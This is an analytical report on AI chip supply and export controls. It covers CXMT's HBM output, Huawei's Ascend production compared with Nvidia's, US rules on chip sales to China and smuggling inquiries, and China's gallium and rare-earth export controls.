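Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, founded CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei, which provided about 80% of the money for its first phase. The company licensed DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda and from competitors in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It made its first annual profit in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier, with 10% of global revenue.

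CXMT has not yet repeated its success with ordinary DRAM in HBM. It makes most of its memory on a process comparable to one the three leaders introduced around 2019, and can probably move one generation further without EUV machines, as Micron did. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-die HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E. By August it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

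Reuters gave more detail in late October, citing two people familiar with the plans. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Its yield was 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and its product was likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Although HBM3E is nominally one generation behind HBM4, CXMT's version is therefore closer to two generations behind in performance.

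CXMT also devotes few of its wafers to HBM, as estimates by Wang and colleagues show:

| End of year | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM, wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The share is small partly because yields are low and partly because ordinary DRAM is more profitable. A CXMT wafer produces more than three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, at a higher margin. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and their figures assume this. If the government pushed harder than they assume, HBM output could grow faster than the table shows, but China's supply of ordinary memory would suffer.

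### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up four sources of memory. The last column is a calculation from the chips' published bandwidth.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 31% |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 36% |
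| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 25% |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 8% |

The total is 1.5 million chips, which matches the number the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship. The match is weak evidence that the individual rows are accurate, because errors in them could cancel out. The 950PR figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans.

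The 910C figure adds 150,000 chips to the 280,000 from the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, leaving enough of the stockpile for those 280,000 chips in 2026. The old stacks cannot go into the 950DT, which needs faster memory and at least 24 gigabytes per stack.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. It took the unusual revenue of two distributors suspected of supplying China, assumed that all of it came from HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. If the distributors charged $45 a gigabyte, the 2026 revenue would correspond to about 27,000 chips instead of 80,000.

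The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. They would need 960,000 working stacks, even before packaging losses, and each stack would have to deliver about 1 terabyte a second. That is the speed of HBM3E, which in October CXMT was still preparing to produce. Huawei and CXMT could get around this with a custom design, as Wang and colleagues expect, but neither company has said who makes the 950DT's memory. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei ships the 96-gigabyte version. The same amount of memory would supply only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte chips.

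Demand is unlikely to be the limit. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that the AI developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, which is half Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

### The gap with Nvidia under Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also models a Huawei that has no stockpile, no smuggled HBM and no chips with ordinary memory. This shows what China's own HBM industry could support. The gap in computing power is then the product of two ratios:

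gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 2026 gap is much larger than the real one, because Huawei's other sources of memory lift its total output to almost 4% of Nvidia's. The change between 2026 and 2028 is more informative. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia and enough logic dies to go with it, it could produce 37% as much computing power in 2026 but only 11% in 2028, because Nvidia's logic is improving faster. More memory would raise Huawei's output in both years, but by 2028 memory alone could no longer bring it close to Nvidia.

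The gap in bandwidth is smaller and shrinks faster. Nvidia and Huawei get almost the same bandwidth per gigabyte in 2026, but Nvidia gets 2.9 times as much in 2028. Bandwidth may be the better measure for running large models with many users, where memory is usually the limit.

For these results, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia buys 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Chinese competitors take more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. Epoch AI treats the wafer figures in the CXMT table as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

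At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would start 360,000 HBM wafers in a year. But if its monthly capacity climbs steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 during 2026, it would start at most about 111,000 wafers early enough for them to become chips that year. Epoch AI says its two timing adjustments cut its 2026 estimate for Huawei by a factor of four. A faster or slower start at CXMT could therefore change the 73-fold gap considerably.

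Nvidia's plans are the largest uncertainty for 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for each Rubin Ultra, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. If each chip used more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips. If each had 1 terabyte and the same logic, computing power per gigabyte would fall by three quarters, and the total gap would shrink from about 100 times to about 25 times. At 192 gigabytes, the gap would grow to about 130 times. Epoch AI puts the gap above 20 times even at the extremes of its estimates.

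The model also assumes that memory remains Huawei's bottleneck. If Huawei runs short of SMIC logic dies or Chinese packaging first, it will make fewer chips than the model predicts. Most of the wafer and stockpile figures come from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the papers by Patel and Wang, so the agreement between its forecasts and Epoch AI's is not independent confirmation.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

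The shortage has already changed what Huawei builds. Its 950PR and 950DT chips use the same logic dies, which peak at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, but have different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, when a model processes the prompt, and the 950DT for decode, when it generates the answer.

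A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights shows why this makes sense. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, so prefill for a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 quadrillion. At peak speed, either chip would finish that in one second, and the 950PR's slower memory would hardly matter. During decode, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes of weights for each token. For a single user, that limits the 950PR to 32 tokens a second and the 950DT to 80. Huawei can therefore save its HBM for the decode chip.

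It is still unclear what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the 950PR was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT could make very little HBM. The memory's low bandwidth, half that of the older 910C, also fits that explanation.

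TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. A 950DT card cost over 250,000 yuan ($36,000), up 20–50% in two months. The two cards use the same logic dies, so most of the gap of roughly 170,000 yuan probably comes from the memory, its packaging and the scarcity of the finished card.

Splitting the work has drawbacks. After prefill, the 950PR must send the key-value cache to a 950DT. The 43-gigabyte cache in the earlier Llama 3 example would take at least 43 milliseconds over the 1-terabyte-a-second links that Huawei plans. That is a short delay for one user, but thousands of users would compete for the same network. The mix of chips is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's estimates imply more than two 950PRs for every 950DT because ordinary memory is easier to get. But models that reason at length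 before answering need more decode. Operators can use 910Cs for some of the decode until the stockpile runs out.

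## Nvidia's AI chips and Huawei's substitutes

Huawei's shortage of memory limits how many AI chips it can make. How well those chips replace Nvidia's also depends on their speed, price and software, and on how well thousands of them work together. American companies can turn to Google or Amazon for an alternative to Nvidia. Chinese companies have Huawei's Ascend line, smaller domestic designers such as Cambricon, and whatever American chips they can still buy, rent or smuggle.

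### Chip against chip

The closest match for Nvidia's B300 is the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with faster memory. The table uses specifications and prices from Epoch AI, which had to assume a price for the 950DT.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.8 times |
| 8-bit operations a second | 4.5 quadrillion | 1 quadrillion | 4.5 times |
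| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
| Price | $40,000 | $20,000 | |
| 4-bit operations a second per dollar | 340 billion | 100 billion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 200 MB/s | 200 MB/s | None |

The B300 figures are for an ordinary eight-chip server. In Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks the chip reaches 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second.

Huawei trails in arithmetic partly because its two dies have about half the area of Nvidia's. The rest of the gap comes from differences in transistor density, clock speed, power and circuit design. Bandwidth depends on memory, which has improved more slowly than logic across the industry, so being a few years behind puts Huawei at less of a disadvantage in bandwidth.

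Huawei's 950DT is therefore most competitive with Nvidia's B300 when it serves few users at a time, and least competitive in training, prefill and very busy services. Training and prefill mostly need arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is largest. In decode, a chip serving one user performs about four operations per byte it fetches, so bandwidth limits its speed and the B300 is only twice as fast. Serving more users at once increases the arithmetic per byte. If the key-value cache is ignored, the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit at about 125 simultaneous users and the B300 at about 420, and Nvidia's lead grows from 2 to 6.8 times between those two points.

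The tie on bandwidth per dollar also depends on the assumed price. If the Huawei chip costs $36,000, as TrendForce reported for September, the B300 offers 1.8 times as much bandwidth per dollar and six times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei's prefill chip, the 950PR, is a better bargain. It costs about 80,000 yuan ($11,500) and offers roughly half the B300's arithmetic per dollar. But a Chinese company cannot legally buy a B300 for $40,000, so these ratios describe Huawei's competitiveness abroad better than the choice its customers face in China.

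In 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the on-paper performance gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200 that Nvidia released in late 2024.

Huawei plans to catch up using LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another to fit more transistors into the same area. It is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and produce less heat. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and fewer than 2% of stacks would have two good dies unless Huawei tested the dies before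 joining them. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser logic dies in 2028.

### Software

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has refined for almost 20 years. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. The quality of such software can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. That 4.8-fold difference exceeds the B300's lead over the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic.

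In Huawei's best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. This is strong evidence of problems with Huawei's software at the time, but weaker evidence about the 950, because Huawei has since added hardware support for CUDA's style of programming and published many of CANN's components so that outsiders can improve them.

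Nvidia's software became good partly because leading developers kept pushing it to its limits and reporting what broke. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and a chip shortage gives them a strong reason to try. Google's example is somewhat encouraging, since it trains its Gemini models on its own chips without CUDA. But Google has worked on those chips for more than a decade, and its chip designers and model developers are in the same company.

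### Whole systems

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the older 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's B300 rack connects 72 chips. Huawei planned to start shipping a SuperPoD of 8,192 Ascend 950s in late 2026. The SuperPoD's rated 4-bit computing speed is about 15 times that of a B300 rack, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

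The network inside a SuperPoD is also less uniform than the one inside Nvidia's rack, where every chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others at the same time. Traffic that leaves Nvidia's rack is limited to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 terabyte in each direction. That is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. The data may then pass through a rack of 64 chips, a group of 1,024 and another layer of switches, any of which can be congested. Huawei has not published the speed between distant chips, which a buyer would need to know to judge the system.

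This design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip stores and reads fewer weights. Because the messages between chips are small, slower links do less harm. Large training runs are harder on the network because chips must regularly combine their results, and one slow link or broken part can hold up thousands of chips. Bigger systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail. Huawei's systems probably narrow the gap in practice, especially for inference, but there are too few results from real workloads to say by how much.

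### Google's and Amazon's chips

American developers have better alternatives. Google's seventh-generation tensor processing unit (TPU), Ironwood, performs about 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, slightly more than the B300, with almost as much memory bandwidth. Google links up to 9,216 of them in one system, using optical switches to join cubes of 64 chips. As in Huawei's design, the speed of communication between chips therefore depends on where they are in the network. Amazon's Trainium3 is slower, at about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second, and Amazon competes mainly on price.

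Outside customers also use Amazon's and Google's chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains on both as well as on Nvidia's, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPUs. Moving to a new kind of chip takes months of engineering, but Anthropic's example shows that a well-funded developer can do it.

Nvidia is therefore hard to replace quickly, but it is not a chokepoint for American firms. It is one for China, because the strongest alternatives are also American and fall under the same export rules. Google and Amazon also depend on TSMC for logic dies and on the same three companies for high-bandwidth memory, so their chips do not avoid the chokepoints further up the supply chain. A blockade of Taiwan would stop production of their chips as well as Nvidia's.

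### Counting in H100-equivalents

To compare the two companies' output, Epoch AI converts each chip into a number of H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit speed ÷ H100's 8-bit speed)

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100. Because the 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead, which makes a 910C about 0.79 of an H100.

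| 2026 output, estimated | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 0.51 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so it produces 26 times as much computing power. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and would be 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. If developers ran 8-bit models on the 910C at its 16-bit speed, that chip would count as only 0.39, and Huawei's total would fall to about 710,000.

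An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networks and software. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia on the same measure, so Huawei's share rises to roughly 5%. Accounting for software would lower that share, because Nvidia's customers can generally use more of a chip's peak speed.

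Company output is also a poor measure of national computing power. Nvidia's total includes chips it sells worldwide, some of which Chinese developers end up using. That total leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, just as Huawei's leaves out Cambricon's.

### US rules on selling chips to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting chips that had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified version in China as the A800.

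A year later the department dropped the link limit and added limits on performance density, the score divided by the area of the die. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic performance severely but gave it 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for decode, a strength the rules did not account for because they measured only arithmetic.

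The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it within months. In December it said it would allow the much faster H200 and AMD's MI325X. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial for those two chips with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments to China at half of each chip's US sales and required exporters to attest that their customers had checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips.

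The cap would still have let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that is about as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Khawam puts it at roughly twice what Chinese factories would make. The two comparisons are consistent because Huawei's total falls to about 500,000 without the chips that use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

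Congress responded with the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, sorts chips into two groups.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment under the April bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Congress reviews each licence, because of the chip's memory bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | Congress reviews each licence |
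| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Congress reviews each licence |
| Nvidia B300 | At least 54,000 | Denial |

The bill would require officials to deny licences for chips that score 21,000 or more, just above the MI325X. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold would be 4,800, and lower still for dense chips, so Nvidia could not easily design another H20. For the other group, officials would have to send Congress the proposed licence 30 days in advance and certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or memory to American buyers. The bill would also cancel existing licences.

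Congressional review is a weak check because, to stop a sale, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and then probably override the president's veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms exports since the 1970s, and its members have introduced about 300 resolutions, but none has blocked a sale. The automatic denials would probably have more effect than the reviews.

The Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling. An earlier version from the House Select Committee on China gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill passed its House committee by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) says the checks could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, and expects the extra work to require ten officials. A softer amendment filed in the U.S. House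 (2026) in June would start with an assessment of which methods are reliable.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the requirements were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

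The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 takes language from both acts as well as the MATCH Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, the former US official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, for 18 months. The bill was awaiting votes on 9 December, and until it becomes law, the H200 remains available to Chinese buyers case by case.

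### Smuggling, rental and the Megaspeed inquiry

Restricted chips can reach Chinese developers through diversion, in which a company in a third country buys servers, apparently for its own use, and then passes them on. Servers are much easier to move than lithography machines, and one lost shipment does not expose the rest of the trade.

In remote rental, a Chinese developer uses chips in a data centre abroad over the internet, which generally does not count as an export. The April version of the AI Overwatch Act would require a licence for chips that go to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, but not for chips that a foreign company buys and rents out. The December bill would go further and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to McGuire. A government can stop rental more easily than it can recover smuggled chips, since the owner can switch off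 a customer's account. But the owner has to know who the customer really is, as foundries do when they take orders.

Congress is investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). US officials also accuse a former Megaspeed executive, who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this. These are allegations, and as of 9 December no published finding had established that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Nvidia broke the law.

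Huang conceded to senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had previously said he was certain this was not happening, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he never gave the executive confidential information, and that Nvidia has not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. Lawmakers from both parties doubted his account. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance persuaded lawmakers to back the export bills.

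### Should the United States sell?

One argument for selling is revenue. If Nvidia sold 900,000 H200s at $30,000 each, it would earn $27 billion, and a 25% tariff would bring the Treasury almost $7 billion. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, also argued that bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei and Cambricon, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. Huang likewise argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

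Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most, and gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason. FDD Action (2026) adds that American buyers should not have to queue behind Chinese ones. This objection is stronger while memory is scarce, because the memory in 900,000 H200s would be enough for about 440,000 B300s.

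The dispute depends largely on whether American chips would displace Huawei's or add to them. In 2026 they would mostly add to them, because the supply of memory limits Huawei's output and rising Ascend prices suggest that it can sell everything it makes. The Chinese government also protects Huawei's market regardless of US policy. It told companies not to buy the H20, then paused H200 orders, and later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring buyers to take domestic chips too. Sacks's argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips it could not sell.

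His point about software is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers use more domestic chips than before but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. DeepSeek, a leading developer, now plans to build a data centre with Ascend 950DTs instead. Each large model that runs on Ascend helps Huawei find and fix faults in CANN. Denying China Nvidia's chips therefore reduces its computing power now but probably speeds up the improvement of Huawei's software, which may matter more once Huawei can make more chips.

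## Gallium, rare earths and photoresists

The United States and its allies control most of the supplies described so far. China's strongest position is in refined minerals, including gallium and the rare earths, and Japan's is in the photoresists that lithography machines expose. All these materials cost very little compared with the chips that depend on them, but some would take far longer to replace than others.

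### What the materials do

AI accelerators use little gallium, because their logic dies and HBM consist mainly of silicon. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide in lasers and radio chips, and gallium nitride in radar and power supplies. Data centres use some of these lasers and power supplies, but a gallium shortage would affect radar makers well before TSMC. *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Schnebele, 2026), reports that the two compounds have no effective substitute in many defence uses.

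Germanium, which China controls under the same rules as gallium, is used more directly in logic chips. Chipmakers grow silicon-germanium in parts of the transistor to speed up the current, and in the 2 nm generation they also use it as a temporary layer between sheets of silicon. These uses take tiny amounts of germanium, far less than fibre optics and infrared lenses.

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry, and in chipmaking they matter most in the equipment. Magnets of neodymium, iron and boron drive the stages of a lithography machine, often with some dysprosium or terbium to keep them magnetic when hot. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide because plasma wears it away slowly and few particles fall on the wafer. A chip factory has to renew the coatings but rarely has to replace the magnets, so a magnet embargo would hurt ASML before its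 customers.

A photoresist for fine patterns contains a polymer, a solvent, a compound that releases acid when light hits it, and a base that stops the acid from spreading. After exposure, a tool bakes the wafer, and each acid molecule sets off many reactions that make the surrounding polymer soluble. A developer liquid then washes the exposed polymer away.

EUV light makes the photoresist recipe harder to get right. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons, and the number absorbed varies proportionally more from spot to spot. If a small spot absorbs 400 photons on average, the number typically varies by √400, or 20, which is 5%. With 14 times as many photons, the variation would be about 1.3%. If a spot gets too little light, a hole may not open, which can ruin the die.

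Japanese companies make about 90% of the world's photoresist and almost all of the EUV kind. The leaders are JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024. Unlike gallium, photoresist usually spoils within about a year, so chipmakers cannot keep a long-term stockpile.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Akimitsu compares the largest national share at each stage for several minerals:

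| Material | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China 52% | China 69% | China 90% |
| Graphite | China 32% | China 78% | China 93% |
| Cobalt | Congo 50% | Congo 73% | China 79% |
| Copper | Chile 18% | Chile 23% | China 48% |

China's position in gallium, as in cobalt, comes from its refineries rather than its geology. It has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves, and gallium has no mines of its own. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so 1 kg takes at least 20 tonnes of average bauxite. An alumina refinery dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves too and builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid. Resins can then capture the gallium, and an electric current turns it into metal about 99.99% pure. China made 99% of this primary gallium in 2025, though companies elsewhere also purify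 it further and recycle scrap.

Rare earths are difficult to refine because they occur together and have nearly identical chemistry. Refiners mix an acid solution of the metals with an organic solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each stage doubled the ratio between two elements, ten stages would raise it from 1:1 to about 1,000:1. Many pairs are harder to separate than that, and a plant must separate several pairs, so it needs hundreds of tanks and produces a lot of waste. Chinese companies have decades of experience with this process, and in December 2023 the Chinese government banned exports of the separation technology.

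Private companies outside China had good reasons to leave these businesses. Kazakhstan stopped making primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Akimitsu attributes these exits to cheaper Chinese metal and calls each one individually rational. A company that wants to return has to find ore and committed buyers, while Chinese producers can cut prices until it fails.

### What a price rise costs, and what a loss costs

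Suppose a chip costs C to make and needs a quantity x of some material at a price p. The material's share of the cost is

s = p × x / C

If the price rises by a fraction g, the manufacturer pays an extra p × x × g. Dividing that by C gives

increase in the chip's cost = s × g

If a material makes up 30% of a chip's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the chip's cost by 0.3%. In the earlier example of a cheap material that triples in price, s = 0.001 and g = 2, so the formula gives an increase of 0.2%. For large price rises, the formula gives an upper limit, because the manufacturer may find ways to use less of the material.

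Running out of the material would cost a chipmaker far more than a price rise. An accelerator that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 might need $10 worth of the material. Tripling the material's price would add $20 to the cost of each accelerator. Without the material, the company would lose $30,000 of profit on each one, so it would pay up to about 3,000 times the normal price rather than stop production. It can therefore outbid almost anyone for whatever is still on sale, and makers of cheap goods such as LEDs run short first. Chipmakers are in real danger only if supply stops completely, if a government bars sales to them specifically, or if the material that arrives is unusable.

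In early 2019, one contaminated batch of photoresist spoiled so many wafers at TSMC that the company expected to lose about $550 million in revenue. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, though American companies imported less than $5 million worth of gallium metal that year.

### China's controls since 2023

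China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China declared that exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States were "not to be permitted in principle" (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Exports of finished magnets in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. This hurt carmakers more than ASML or its customers, and Ford stopped making one of its SUVs in Chicago for a week.

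In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign-made magnets and similar products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, much as the United States does for technology under its foreign direct product rule. The new rules targeted chips directly. Chinese officials would have reviewed each sale for use in logic chips at 14 nm and below, advanced memory, or the tools to make them. Within weeks, the two presidents met in South Korea and China suspended the rules for a year. In return, Washington suspended a new rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This is the clearest case of China winning a concession on American export controls through its own mineral controls.

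China's suspensions of its new rare earth controls and of its ban on critical mineral exports were both due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) give the new dates. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describe what stayed in force.

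| Chinese measure | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users, December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths and foreign-made products, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

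The suspension of the gallium ban has changed little in practice. Chinese customs data show no gallium metal going to the United States since June 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). In November, Chinese officials approved a shipment of less than a tonne, at most about 5% of what American companies use in a year. Officials can still block exports without a ban by withholding licences, and they don't have to give a reason.

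### Prices, trade and ways around the ban

Schnebele's figures show what happened in the United States:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports, kg | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports, kg | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption, kg | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Import price of the metal, $ per kg | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |

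*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes that China raised prices but failed to gain lasting leverage, because American consumption hardly changed. US gallium import data support this conclusion. Canada, Japan and Germany replaced China as the main suppliers, and imports more than doubled in the year of the ban. In 2025, imports exceeded consumption by about 6 tonnes while consumers' own stocks stayed flat, so traders or the government may have been building a reserve.

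However, the consumption figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Gallium makes up 48% of the weight of gallium arsenide, so the wafers imported in 2022 contained about 200 tonnes of it, ten times the reported consumption. The figure must therefore leave out most of the gallium in imported wafers, where the large drop occurred. Kumar and Kotasthane suggest that American wafer production made up for the drop, but 25 tonnes of gallium metal is enough for only about 52 tonnes of gallium arsenide, and wafer imports in 2025 were 314 tonnes below their 2022 level.

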